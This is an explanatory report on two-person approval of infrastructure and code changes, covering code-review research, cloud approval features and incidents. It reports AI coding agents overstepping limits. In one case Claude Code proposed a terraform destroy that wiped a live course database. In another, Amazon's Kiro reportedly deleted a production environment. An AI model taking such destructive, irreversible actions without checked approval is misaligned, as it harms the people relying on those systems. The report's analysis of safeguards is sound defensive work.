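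Terraform plans changes by comparing the configuration files with its state file, a record of the infrastructure it manages, so a wrong or missing state file produces a bad plan that looks normal. By default, Terraform keeps this file on the computer where somebody runs it, and HashiCorp's *State* warns that losing the file can mean losing the record. Terraform may then plan to build everything again. HashiCorp has also documented plans to create resources that already existed, because Terraform didn't have permission to read them. If the state file describes a different system from the one the engineer intends to change, Terraform may destroy the wrong system.

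### The DataTalks.Club database

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches free courses on data and machine learning. In February 2026, an AI agent working for him destroyed the database behind the DataTalks.Club course platform, which held two and a half years of students' work. He described the incident in his newsletter, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026).

Grigorev wanted to move another website to AWS. To save $5–10 a month, he put it in the same Terraform project as the course platform, although the agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, advised keeping them separate. At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, he had the agent run the plan and apply commands from a new laptop. He later said in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the plan listed about a hundred new resources when he had expected five or six. The agent had permission to run commands without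 asking him, so it was already applying the plan when he noticed the number.

Grigorev stopped the build. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the course platform and had started to build everything again. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder, including the real state file, to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and he didn't notice. When the agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to clean up, he thought that made sense. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers that ran the platform.

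Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The mistake produced the duplicates, but Terraform destroys only what is recorded in its state file, so it couldn't have destroyed the platform until the correct file replaced the empty one.

Deleting the database had also deleted its automated backups. Grigorev paid about 10 percent more for faster AWS support, whose staff found a copy that he couldn't see in his account. They restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. AWS's documentation says only that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days.

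A second reader could have stopped the loss at four points:

1. **The shared project.** A colleague could have asked whether saving $10 a month was worth putting a live platform within reach of the new site's commands.
2. **The hundred new resources.** Grigorev spotted these himself, but only after the work had begun. If Terraform had waited for approval, there would have been no duplicates to delete.
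3. **The state file.** Once the agent had unpacked the archive, a colleague who listed the file's contents would have seen the course database in it.
4. **The destroy command.** Terraform can produce a plan for a destroy like any other, and this one would have named the course database.

The fourth was the best chance to catch the mistake, because the reader didn't need to know about the laptop or the archive. Anyone who knew that the job was to remove duplicates could see that the course database didn't belong on the list. But the reader would have needed to see the list. A colleague who heard only that the agent wanted to clean up with `terraform destroy` would probably have agreed, as Grigorev did.

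Grigorev runs the platform alone, so he had no colleague to ask at 11 p.m. He told Rootly that an approval pipeline would be overkill if he had to approve his own requests. He now reads every plan and runs the commands himself, keeps the state file in shared storage, and uses deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS. He also keeps backups outside Terraform and restores a copy every night to check that it works. The AWS protection would have saved the database but not the network or servers around it. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` would have rejected the whole command.

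## What peer review of code catches and misses

Program code rarely comes with a list of effects like Terraform's, so the approver has to read the edited lines. Programmers have checked each other's code this way for about fifty years, and research suggests they catch some kinds of fault better than others.

### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Michael Fagan described the formal version at IBM in 1976, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. About four people inspected each piece of code: its designer, its programmer, a tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. A code inspection had four steps:

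1. Preparation: each person studied the code alone, at about 125 lines an hour, using a checklist of common errors.
2. Inspection: one person paraphrased the code aloud to the others, at about 150 lines an hour. The team recorded errors but didn't stop to solve them.
3. Rework: the programmer fixed every recorded error.
4. Follow-up: the moderator checked the fixes. If they touched more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

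At these rates, four people would spend about 59 hours on 1,000 lines before anyone fixed anything. Fagan thought this worthwhile because errors cost 10 to 100 times as much to fix late in a project. In one insurance program, inspections of the design and code found 82 percent of the errors known after six months of use. But that was a single small project with two programmers, and the figure leaves out errors nobody had noticed by then.

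Few teams would spend 59 hours on an ordinary change. Most now use a *pull request*, a proposed change that waits for approval before it joins the team's shared code. Suppose the shop wants free delivery on orders of £50 or more:

1. Ravi edits his own copy of the code and opens a pull request with a short description. Automatic tests run.
2. Mei reads the description and the original request, then opens the *diff*, a display of the lines that Ravi removed and added.
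3. She checks whether the tests cover the new rule and attaches comments to particular lines.
4. Ravi replies or edits the code, and she looks at the new version.
5. She approves, and the change joins the shared code.

Reviewers don't have to meet, and a reviewer such as Mei decides when to read the code and for how long. Reviews today usually omit Fagan's trained moderator, compulsory checklist and set reading rate.

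Suppose Ravi's code should give free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but gives it only on orders *over* £50. Mei has a good chance of seeing this mistake when she reviews his code, because it's in the diff. Now suppose the shop's refund program includes a £4 delivery charge in every refund. After Ravi's change, it will refund £4 that some customers never paid. Ravi didn't edit the refund program, so it isn't in the diff, and Mei will think of it only if she already knows how refunds work. Traditional review tools don't show which other parts of a system a change could affect, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026).

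### What reviewers comment on

Code review at Microsoft focused less on defects than staff expected. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, watched 17 employees review code, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the top reason for review for 44 percent of managers and the same share of programmers, but only 14 percent of the comments were about defects. Another 29 percent suggested improvements such as clearer code. Questions and answers about what the change meant were the second most common kind of comment.

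Sixty-five of the 78 comments about defects concerned logic errors, most of them simple ones like the £50 slip. Six concerned high-level problems and five concerned security. Some interviewees complained that reviewers criticized formatting because it was easy.

A low share of comments about faults doesn't mean that reviewers catch few of them. A review with ten remarks about naming and one that prevents a double charge is a very good review. Bacchelli and Bird also couldn't count the faults that reviewers missed. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a stronger conclusion by Czerwonka and colleagues, that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. But it cites this to support its argument that AI agents should replace human inspection.

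The main obstacle to reviewing code at Microsoft was understanding the change. Of the programmers surveyed, 91 percent said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82 percent said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. This is good evidence for choosing an approver who knows the system, though it is self-reported.

Google has required code review since its early days, mainly so that programmers would write code that others could understand. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed records of 9 million reviewed changes there. The median change altered 24 lines, and about 90 percent touched fewer than ten files. Fewer than a quarter had more than one reviewer. The whole process took a median of under four hours, compared with 15 to 20 hours in earlier figures for Microsoft, AMD and Chrome OS.

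In a survey that asked 44 Google engineers about one recent change each, only two said the review comments had found a bug. Google's programmers made about 20,000 changes each working day, so if the 44 were typical, reviewers were catching about 900 bugs a day. A sample of 44 volunteers can't support a figure that exact, but it does show how review can be worth having even if it finds no bugs in most changes.

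### Whether reviewed code fails less

The best-known attempt to link review to later failures covers three open-source projects: Qt, which programmers use to build applications, and the graphics and medical-imaging toolkits VTK and ITK. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, counted the defects that each project fixed in the six months after a release, and compared components (folders of code) by how their changes had gone through review. Their counts give these shares for three of the four releases:

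| Release | Components with every change reviewed | Share of these with a later defect | Other components | Share of these with a later defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0 | 1,201 | 18% | 138 | 23% |
| Qt 5.1 | 1,175 | 11% | 162 | 35% |
| ITK 4.3 | 125 | 16% | 93 | 4% |

Only Qt 5.1 shows a clear difference in favour of review. The difference is reversed in ITK, but only 24 of its components had a defect. These raw shares also don't account for how error-prone each component already was, so McIntosh and colleagues built statistical models that allowed for size, earlier defects and the number of occasional authors. In those models, review coverage helped to explain defects in Qt 5.0 and VTK but not in Qt 5.1 or ITK. The raw shares and the models show the benefit in different Qt releases, so having a review at all seems to make a modest difference at best.

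The quality of the review may matter more than its coverage. McIntosh and colleagues studied components with full review coverage and measured three signs of a weak review: the author alone approved the change, nobody else on the team commented, or the change was approved at more than 200 lines an hour. Components with many undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases they could test. Self-approval and hasty approval were each significantly linked to defects in only one release.

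The study's main result is that a typical Qt 5.0 component would have five post-release defects if at least 84 percent of its changes had been approved only by their authors. But the model rounds every fraction up, so a prediction of 4.1 becomes five and 0.1 becomes one.

Neglect could also explain both the lack of discussion and the defects. Several Qt components that existed to support older programs had almost no discussion, perhaps because the team had turned to newer features. In that case, requiring comments on those changes wouldn't have helped much unless people also started to care about the code. The longer version of the study, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015), found that reviewers' expertise was also significantly linked to quality.

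### Looking for security holes

Security faults are harder to see because the code does what its author meant but also something an attacker wants. For a study in the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*, researchers hired 30 people to review the security of a content management system, the software behind a website, that had seven known vulnerabilities. No reviewer found them all. Effectiveness was low overall and varied widely, and neither experience nor education predicted it. Reviewers who reported more real faults also tended to report more false ones, so a company can't pick its best reviewers by counting the problems they raise.

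The hired reviewers knew they were looking for security holes. Someone reviewing an ordinary pull request usually has other things in mind, and Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues note in *Less is More* that developers often miss even common, easily detected vulnerabilities during review. The hired reviewers were new to the code, though, and a colleague would have known it better. A company with sensitive code should still ask someone to look specifically for security faults, rather than assume an ordinary approval covers them.

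### Silent approvals

Rubber-stamping leaves signs in the records, but each has an innocent explanation. The most obvious sign is an approval without a comment. Sadowski and colleagues found that most changes at Google had one reviewer and no comments beyond the approval.

Reviewers who approve a change without comment may still have reviewed it carefully. More than a tenth of Google's changes altered a single line, and a correct one-line change may need no comment. Google also runs tests and automatic analysis, which deal with many of the points a reviewer would otherwise raise. Reviewers comment less as authors gain experience, and people in their first year get more than twice as many comments per change. Some discussion also goes unrecorded. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers at Microsoft went to talk to the author in person 20 to 40 percent of the time.

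Google's logs suggest that its reviewers read changes rather than just clicking a button to approve them. The median developer reviewed four changes a week and spent 2.6 hours doing so, or roughly 40 minutes a change. This estimate is crude because it divides one median by another and the two come from different periods.

A review comment doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the code carefully. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 multi-file pull requests from 182 open-source projects. Files that drew comments were no less likely than other files to turn up in later bug fixes. This doesn't show that commenting is useless, because complicated files probably attract both comments and bugs. But a manager who rewards comments will get more comments and possibly no better review.

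Another sign is an approval time that doesn't grow with the size of the change. At Google, the median wait for a first response grew from under an hour for small changes to about five hours for very large ones. But a change spends most of the time before approval waiting to be read. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found no evidence that certain types of code change merged faster than others, which could mean that reviewers treat them all alike or that the waiting time hides the difference.

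The time between submission and approval is more useful as a minimum. If Mei approves Ravi's 600-line change a minute after he submits it, she hasn't read it, because at 200 lines an hour that would take three hours. If she approves it two days later, the record doesn't show how long she spent reading it. McIntosh and colleagues' measure of haste likewise catches reviews that were certainly rushed but misses those where the reviewer waited a day and then rushed.

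Reviewers also give each file less attention as a change grows. In Rahman and colleagues' data, each extra file lowered a given file's odds of getting a comment by about 8.7 percent, so ten extra files lowered them by about 60 percent. Most review tools list files alphabetically, so reviewers are tired by the time they reach the files at the end of the alphabet. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and others in which 106 participants were 64 percent more likely to detect a bug in the first file than in the last.

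The effect of a file's position in the review looks much smaller on real projects. Later bug fixes included 56.7 percent of the files listed first and 61.5 percent of those listed thirtieth. Because more than half of all files turned up in fixes, the measure must include many bugs the reviewer could not have seen, so it probably understates the effect of position on detection.

### The xz Utils backdoor

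All of this concerns honest authors. An author who wants to plant a fault can choose one that reviewers tend to miss, or introduce it by a route they don't check.

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that most Linux systems include. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it for years. From 2021, an account under the name Jia Tan sent him useful patches, while other accounts complained that the project moved too slowly and pressed him to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer who could publish releases.

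In February and March 2024 that account published two versions containing a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the remote-login service without logging in. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long, traced the delay to the compression library, and announced the backdoor on 29 March. The bad versions had reached test and development editions of several Linux systems, but not most of the stable ones.

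The attacker hid the harmful code in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files, and put the script that unpacked it only in the release packages, which Linux distributors download and build from. A volunteer who read every public change would have seen some unreadable test data, which is normal for a compression tool, but not the script that used it.

The project had two maintainers but no two-person rule, because either could publish a release alone. Requiring Collin to sign each release might not have been enough, since he trusted his colleague and couldn't have read the test files either. A better second check would have been to rebuild the release package from the public code and compare the two. The extra script would have stood out, though somebody would still have had to ask why it was there. The comparison doesn't depend on anyone's character, which matters when an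 attacker is willing to spend more than two years earning trust.

### Limits on size and speed

For honest changes, the research supports some working limits, with varying confidence:

| Limit | Support | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Read about 150 lines an hour, and treat anything over 200 as rushed | Fagan's rate for inspecting systems code; McIntosh and colleagues' threshold for haste | Haste had a significant link with defects in one release of three |
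| Stop after two hours | Fagan found that most teams became less efficient after that | An observation at IBM, not an experiment |
| Keep most changes to tens of lines | Sadowski and colleagues' median of 24 | Shows that small changes are workable, not that reviewers catch more |
| Be wary above about ten files | Rahman and colleagues found the lowest bug rate there | Very small changes also had higher rates |
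| Give each change one purpose | *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, on unrelated edits hiding faults | A summary of earlier research |

Fagan's reading rate shouldn't apply to all code. The inspectors who found 82 percent of the errors in the insurance program went through its code at 539 statements an hour, more than three times his rate for systems code. A team can start at 200 lines an hour and slow down for code that moves money or controls access.

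At 150 lines an hour, Mei can review 300 lines in a two-hour sitting, so Ravi's 600-line change would take her two sittings. If 540 of those lines only rename things and 60 change how the shop calculates a payment, he should send them as two pull requests. The tests and a quick look will be enough to check most of the renaming, and she can spend twenty minutes reading the other 60 lines carefully.

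Splitting a change into small parts also helps a dishonest author. Ravi could add a harmless-looking setting in March, then in May add a harmless-looking line that reads it. The xz attacker similarly kept the harmful code separate from the script that unpacked it. When a small change relies on something an earlier change added, Mei should look at the earlier change too.

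## Making the system enforce the approval

If Ravi can release a change without Mei's review, her review is optional, however carefully she does it. Amazon's outage of 5 March 2026 followed a deployment that had skipped the company's approval process. To make approval compulsory, the system that carries out the change has to reject any request that lacks it.

Suppose Ravi wants to delete an old backup vault called orders-2019. A fully enforced two-person rule would work like this:

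1. Ravi submits the exact action: delete the vault orders-2019.
2. The system notifies the people entitled to approve it and waits for a quorum.
3. It refuses any approval from Ravi himself.
4. It ties each approval to a *fingerprint* of the request, a short code computed from the request's full contents. Changing even one letter produces a different code.
5. It cancels the request if too few people approve it within, say, a day.
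6. A separate account, which Ravi can't log in to, checks the fingerprint again and deletes the vault.
7. The system logs who asked, who agreed and what happened, in a place that none of them can edit.
8. Anyone who wants to change these settings has to go through the same steps.

Commercial products have many of these parts, but customers have to switch most of them on.

### Naming the action

If Ravi asks for permission to "tidy the backups" and Mei agrees, he can delete last night's copy without breaking any rule.

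In Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, an approval can allow more than the operation it was requested for. A company can protect its backup vaults with a separate object, the Resource Guard, which a security administrator owns. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* explains that a backup administrator who wants to perform a dangerous operation on a vault asks the security administrator for a temporary role on the Guard. The security administrator removes the role after the operation. But the role covers every operation that the Guard protects, so someone who got it to shorten how long a vault keeps its backups could use it to delete them.

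AWS's multi-party approval holds a single named operation until the approvers respond. Approvers see who made the request and when, the operation, the account and region, and the requester's comments (AWS, *How Multi-party approval works*). AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* (2026) lists only four supported operations: giving someone access to a specially protected backup vault for recovery, revoking that access, attaching an approval team to a vault, and detaching a team. Deleting a vault isn't on the list, so Ravi's request would need a different safeguard.

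Google Workspace, a service for company email and documents, comes closer to showing approvers the effect of a change. If an administrator tries to turn off two-step sign-in, the approver sees the current and proposed settings, according to Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions*.

### Counting the approvers

AWS's *Create an approval team* requires at least three approvers and a threshold of at least two approvals, and recommends setting the threshold below the size of the team. Google Workspace and Intune, Microsoft's service for managing a company's laptops and phones, require one approver besides the requester.

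Requiring more approvers makes it harder for an attacker to get a change approved, but also harder to get enough approvals in time. Suppose each approver independently has a 90 percent chance of answering in time and a 5 percent chance of having a compromised account.

| Quorum | Chance that enough approvers answer | Chance that the attacker controls enough accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 97.2% | 0.7% |
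| 3 of 3 | 72.9% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring three of five approvers is safer than requiring two of three, because an attacker must compromise three accounts instead of two. It is also more reliable, because changes can still be approved when two approvers are unavailable instead of only one. Adding approvers without raising the threshold makes an attack easier, since the attacker has more accounts to choose from.

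Approvers' accounts may not be independent, because whoever runs the login system can reset every approver's password and vote in their names. In February 2026, AWS began emailing each approver a six-digit code when they vote (AWS, 2026), which prevents this unless the same person also controls the company's email.

The system also has to recognise the author of a change so that it can block self-approval. Intune blocks it even for a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a company's Microsoft systems, according to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*.

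GitHub, where many teams keep their code, has more gaps. A team can set rules for a *protected branch*, usually the version of the code that goes live. One rule requires a pull request for every change, but GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* points out that the pull request doesn't need an approval unless the team also sets a required number. Even then, Ravi could add code to a pull request that Mei opened and approve it as her reviewer. An optional setting prevents this by requiring approval from someone other than the last person who added code.

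Some teams approve changes in another tool, which reports the result to GitHub as a *status check*. Anyone with permission to edit the code can set the result of a check, so engineers could mark their own changes as approved. To prevent this, the team has to configure GitHub to accept the result only from a specific app. Anyone who can edit the code can also dismiss an absent reviewer's objection, unless the team restricts who may do so.

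### Tying the approval to one version

Suppose Mei approves a two-line fix to the shop's checkout page at 3 p.m. At 3:05 Ravi adds a line that copies customers' card numbers to his own server, and at 3:06 he releases everything under her approval. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* calls this a "just-in-time attack". An honest author can also release unreviewed code by making one last fix after the review.

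GitHub has two optional ways to prevent an old approval from covering code that changed later. One is to dismiss stale approvals. *About protected branches* explains that GitHub records the difference between the old and new code at the moment of approval and, if the team has turned this setting on, cancels the approval when that difference changes. Other people's work can also change it, so a busy team will have to approve some pull requests again.

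The other option, which is weaker, is to require approval from someone other than the last contributor. Suppose a team requires two approvals, Mei and Owen give them, and Ravi then adds more code. Mei's approval of the new version is enough, because Owen's old approval still counts even though he never saw the addition. GitHub recommends dismissing stale approvals if a team is worried about this.

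SLSA, a security standard for the path that software takes from its programmers to its users, makes re-approval a requirement. SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2, which added a *source track* for how organisations manage their code. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels. An organisation:

1. keeps its code in a version control system;
2. preserves the history and records how each version came about;
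3. enforces its own rules by technical means;
4. requires two trusted people to agree to every change to protected branches.

At Level 4, the approval has to cover the final version, including anything the author added during the review. It also applies only to the place it was given for. If Mei approves code for a test copy of the shop, Ravi can't move it to the live shop without another review. GitHub had a related fault until it changed its rules (GitHub, 2023). It could combine approvals from separate pull requests, which let people merge code into a protected branch without an approved pull request.

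A fingerprint is easy to use when the change is a file. Approval of a database command has to cover the full command and the name of the database, because a command that is harmless on a test copy may do serious damage to the live database.

### Expiry and execution

An approval can go out of date even if nobody changes the request. Mei may be right on Monday that nobody uses a database column, but by Friday a colleague's new report may depend on it.

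AWS requests expire after 24 hours, and AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* states that no response counts as a rejection. Google gives approvers three days. In Intune, the requester must return after approval and press "Complete", which gives them a last chance to reconsider. The request expires if nobody acts on it within three days. Intune doesn't notify anyone about new requests or approvals, so an urgent change can wait until somebody checks. On Azure, the approval lasts as long as the temporary role does, so if the security administrator forgets to remove the role and hasn't set a time limit, the backup administrator no longer needs anybody's agreement.

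If Ravi's own account can delete the vault directly, he can do so without requesting approval. AWS, Google and Intune prevent this by building the check into the service, which holds the protected action for approval even when the requester has permission to perform it. Once the operation is approved, AWS checks the requester's permissions again and uses them to run it. If the company has removed Ravi's access since he made the request, the operation won't run.

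A company's own databases and servers rarely have a built-in approval check. For these systems, the company should move permission to make dangerous changes from its engineers to a release account that acts only on approved requests, as it would for Terraform's saved plan files. That account becomes the most valuable one to steal, so engineers shouldn't be able to edit the program that uses it or read its password without approval either.

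The check also has to cover every route to the action. An administrator can use Intune through a web page or its *API*, the interface that other programs use, and Microsoft (2026) says approval applies to both. Google has a separate setting for protecting API calls, so a company could protect the web page but still let a script make the same change without approval.

### A log that shows the gaps

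A log lets an auditor match changes to approvals and lets the company detect when somebody has bypassed the rule. AWS records each approver's response and how long it took. Under SLSA, the system must create a tamper-resistant record when the change happens.

Enforcement should cover the review settings too. Suppose an administrator of a shop's code turns off the review rule at 2:00, releases a change at 2:02 and turns the rule back on at 2:05. Anyone who checks the settings later that afternoon will see only that the shop requires review. SLSA addresses this with *control continuity*, which requires an organisation that claims a control to show that it has applied without a break since a particular version. A lapse restarts the claim, so the shop could no longer say that its code had been under continuous review since January, for example.

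Some exceptions leave less of a trace than others. A GitHub administrator can list accounts that may bypass the rules. A person has to choose to use an ordinary bypass, and the audit record shows it prominently. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) introduced an exemption that "silently skips enforcement", meant for trusted programs that make many changes. Since May 2026, administrators have also been able to add individual people and service accounts to the bypass list without first creating a team or role (GitHub, 2026). This is convenient, but it also makes it easier to exempt one person and forget about it.

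SLSA has an exception to its two-person review requirement for a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates software libraries. No one person can be able to control the robot's code or identity, and an agent that follows one engineer's instructions would have trouble meeting that condition. Without the exception, two humans would have to review the agent's changes, because SLSA counts only humans as trusted persons.

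### Who can switch it off

An attacker who can disable the approval rule doesn't need an approver. In all five products, someone has to turn the protection on, but the number of people needed to remove it varies.

| System | State before anyone sets it up | When a request or approval lapses | Who can switch the rule off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS multi-party approval | Off | After 24 hours | An administrator, with the approval team's agreement |
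| Azure Resource Guard | Off | When the temporary role ends | A backup administrator who has a role from the security administrator |
| Google Workspace | Off | After 3 days | Apparently any one super administrator |
| Microsoft Intune | Off | After 3 days without progress | An administrator, normally with another's approval |
| GitHub | Off | When the code changes, if the team chose that option | One repository administrator, unless the organisation sets the rule |

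SLSA isn't a product, so its row would be empty. It allows administrators to change security policies, but any lapse breaks the continuity.

AWS has the strictest arrangement. An administrator needs the current team's approval to change the approvers, lower the threshold or detach the team from a vault. AWS's *Delete an approval team* describes the same requirement for deleting an active team. The administrator can delete an inactive team without approval, for instance one that never started because somebody declined the invitation.

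On Azure, a company can exclude many operations from the Resource Guard, including the deletion of backups, but not the removal of the Guard's protection. The Guard ensures a second person's approval only if the backup administrator has no standing role on it. With such a role, he can approve his own requests, and some of the broader roles would even let him delete the Guard. Microsoft says putting the Guard in a separate *tenant*, an organisation's own isolated part of the cloud, gives the most protection.

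Google's protection is off by default and needs at least two super administrators, according to Google (2024). A super administrator can turn it off for the whole company, and Google doesn't mention a second approval in its instructions for doing this. If none is needed, a thief with one super administrator's account could turn off the protection and then make the change. The protection would still catch an honest mistake, since someone who clicks the wrong setting won't turn it off first.

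GitHub's branch protection doesn't apply to administrators unless the team selects an extra option, which an administrator can deselect. A company concerned about this can set the rule for the whole organisation, so that someone who controls only one project can't change it.

An approval rule that also governs changes to the approval team can lock everyone out. If a team needs all three of its approvers and one leaves the company, the other two can't approve a replacement. In March 2026 AWS added test requests for finding approvers who no longer respond (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026). AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends keeping the team in a separate organisation, so that its members can still authorise recovery if an attacker takes over the main one.

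Intune has a similar trap. It requires approvers to belong to a group that has an Intune role, and periodically removes those who don't. If a company starts requiring approval for role changes before it has assigned that role, nobody can approve the assignment. Microsoft's remedy is to delete the approval policy for roles, wait a few minutes, and fix the assignment. The steps don't mention a second person approving the deletion, although Microsoft requires this to create a policy. Intune customers should test whether a single account can delete a policy.

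Emergencies need a planned exception. AWS advises against multi-party approval for operations that can't wait. Microsoft recommends a documented emergency route with a review afterwards. That route could be an account that alerts the whole team when it is used, with two people who each keep a sealed half of the password.

### Stryker's wiped devices

Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, lost much of its computer system on 11 March 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, attackers wiped thousands of its devices with Intune, which companies use to erase lost laptops and phones. Handala, a group that Cybersecurity Dive describes as backed by Iran, claimed responsibility. Bloomberg's *Cyberattack Hits Stryker; Pro-Iran Group Claims Credit* (2026) reported that day that neither Stryker nor any cybersecurity agency had confirmed an Iranian role.

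Estimates of the damage vary widely. Paganini (2026) reported tens of thousands of wiped devices in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*. The security company SOCRadar cited a report by the news site BleepingComputer that attackers wiped nearly 80,000 in three hours. The attackers claimed more than 200,000 systems, according to Whooley (2026), but they had reason to exaggerate.

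Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) say that the attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and that hospitals rescheduled some operations that needed custom-made implants. Stryker had restored its operations by 10 April, but expected a material effect on its first-quarter earnings. It first said it had found no malware, but later reported a malicious file that the attackers had used to run commands and hide their activity, though the file couldn't spread. The updates refer to Stryker's "Microsoft environment" without naming Intune.

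In an alert on 18 March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) urged organisations to give administrators only the permissions they need, use phishing-resistant sign-in methods, and require a second administrator's approval for sensitive actions such as wiping devices. Microsoft had published the same three recommendations days earlier. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* also warns that approval delays changes and that a mistake in choosing the approvers could let unauthorised changes through.

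Neither CISA nor Stryker has said whether Stryker required a second approval for wipes. If it didn't, one stolen administrator account may have been enough. With the rule on, each wipe request would have waited for approval from another account, and somebody might have noticed the pending requests.

If the attack happened as reported, the rule might only have slowed it. According to SOCRadar, the attackers compromised an administrator's account and then created a new Global Administrator, which would have given them two accounts. Intune would accept an approval from the new account only if it belonged to the approver group, but a Global Administrator can normally add accounts to groups. SOCRadar cautions that Stryker hasn't confirmed this sequence.

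Intune's rule therefore works best if the company also protects the membership of the approver group, for example by alerting existing approvers whenever it changes. A limit on wipes per hour would help even if the attackers had two working accounts, and few companies need to erase more than a handful of lost laptops in a day.

### The Kiro outage

The December 2025 outage of AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their AWS spending, involved an authorised user and no attacker. The service failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China.

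In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing several anonymous sources at Amazon, reported that the company's own engineers had been using AWS's coding agent, Kiro. One source said the agent had decided to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the service ran. According to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, the newspaper also reported that Amazon's AI tools had triggered at least two outages in recent months.

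Amazon replied the next day that there had been only one outage. It blamed "user error", in this case a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It also said no customers had asked about the interruption. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports that Amazon told CRN that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, unless the user changes that setting.

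The two accounts are compatible. An agent working under an engineer's role can do whatever the role allows, so an overly broad role would have let Kiro delete the environment, but Kiro would still have had to choose to do it. A better-configured role would have stopped an engineer from making the same mistake by hand, though an engineer might also have hesitated before deleting a live service to fix a problem in it.

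Kiro's request for authorisation isn't a second approval, because it goes to the engineer who is using the agent.

Amazon afterwards introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". This suggests that the role had previously let its holder change production without a colleague's agreement, though Amazon hasn't said so. The new rule may require a colleague to review each change, or only to approve the engineer's access. If it covers only access, Mei could approve Ravi's access for the afternoon, and an agent running under his role could still delete the environment without her seeing the command. The shop could avoid this by giving the agent its own account, with no permission to delete anything in production. The agent would then have to request the deletion, and Mei would see exactly what it proposed to delete.

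## Why approvers stop checking

Software can guarantee that Mei clicks the approval button before Ravi's change goes live, but it can't make her read the change. Psychologists and economists have described four ways in which a second check can weaken even when everybody involved is honest and competent:

- *Diffusion of responsibility*: each person counts on another to act. Ravi sends a change to five engineers, and each assumes that somebody else will look at it.
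- *Social loafing*: people try less hard on a shared task than they would alone. Mei skims the change because Owen has to approve it too.
- *Risk compensation*: people take less care once something protects them. Ravi stops testing his changes properly because Mei will catch his mistakes.
- *The low-prevalence effect*: people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare. Mei has approved 300 good changes in a row and doesn't notice that the next one is bad.

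Any of these can end in a rubber-stamped change, but they make different predictions and call for different remedies.

| Mechanism | Whose care drops | What should make it worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Everyone who could act | More people who could act | Naming one person |
| Social loafing | People who share the task | A partner who seems reliable, or no way to tell who did what | Feedback to each person |
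| Risk compensation | The author | Confidence in the approver | Holding the author to account for faults the approver finds |
| Low-prevalence effect | The approver, even with no partner | Better authors and better tests | Time to correct a hasty answer |

### Waiting for somebody else

In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. One of the voices, a recording, appeared to have a seizure. Among students who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were.

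If real bystanders had acted independently at those rates, somebody would have gone for help 86 percent of the time in a pair and 84 percent in a group of five, so the extra people would not have made help more likely.

When software enforces the approval, five engineers who all ignore Ravi's change will only delay it. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of a remedy at Meta. When an author sent a change to a whole team, the system also assigned it to one person, and those changes spent less time in review.

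Diffusion of responsibility is more dangerous when a change needs two approvals. Mei may assume that Owen is checking the database command while Owen assumes that she is. Both then approve it, and the record shows two reviews even though neither of them checked the command. If Mei is asked whether the command is right and Owen is asked whether anybody still needs the data, neither can rely on the other to do their check.

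### Trying less on a shared task

People clap more quietly and pull less hard on a rope in a group than alone. Domeinski, Manzey and colleagues (2007) looked for the same tendency in a simulated chemical plant, where participants had several jobs at once, including checking an automated process. Those who believed a crewmate was also checking the process checked it less often than those working alone.

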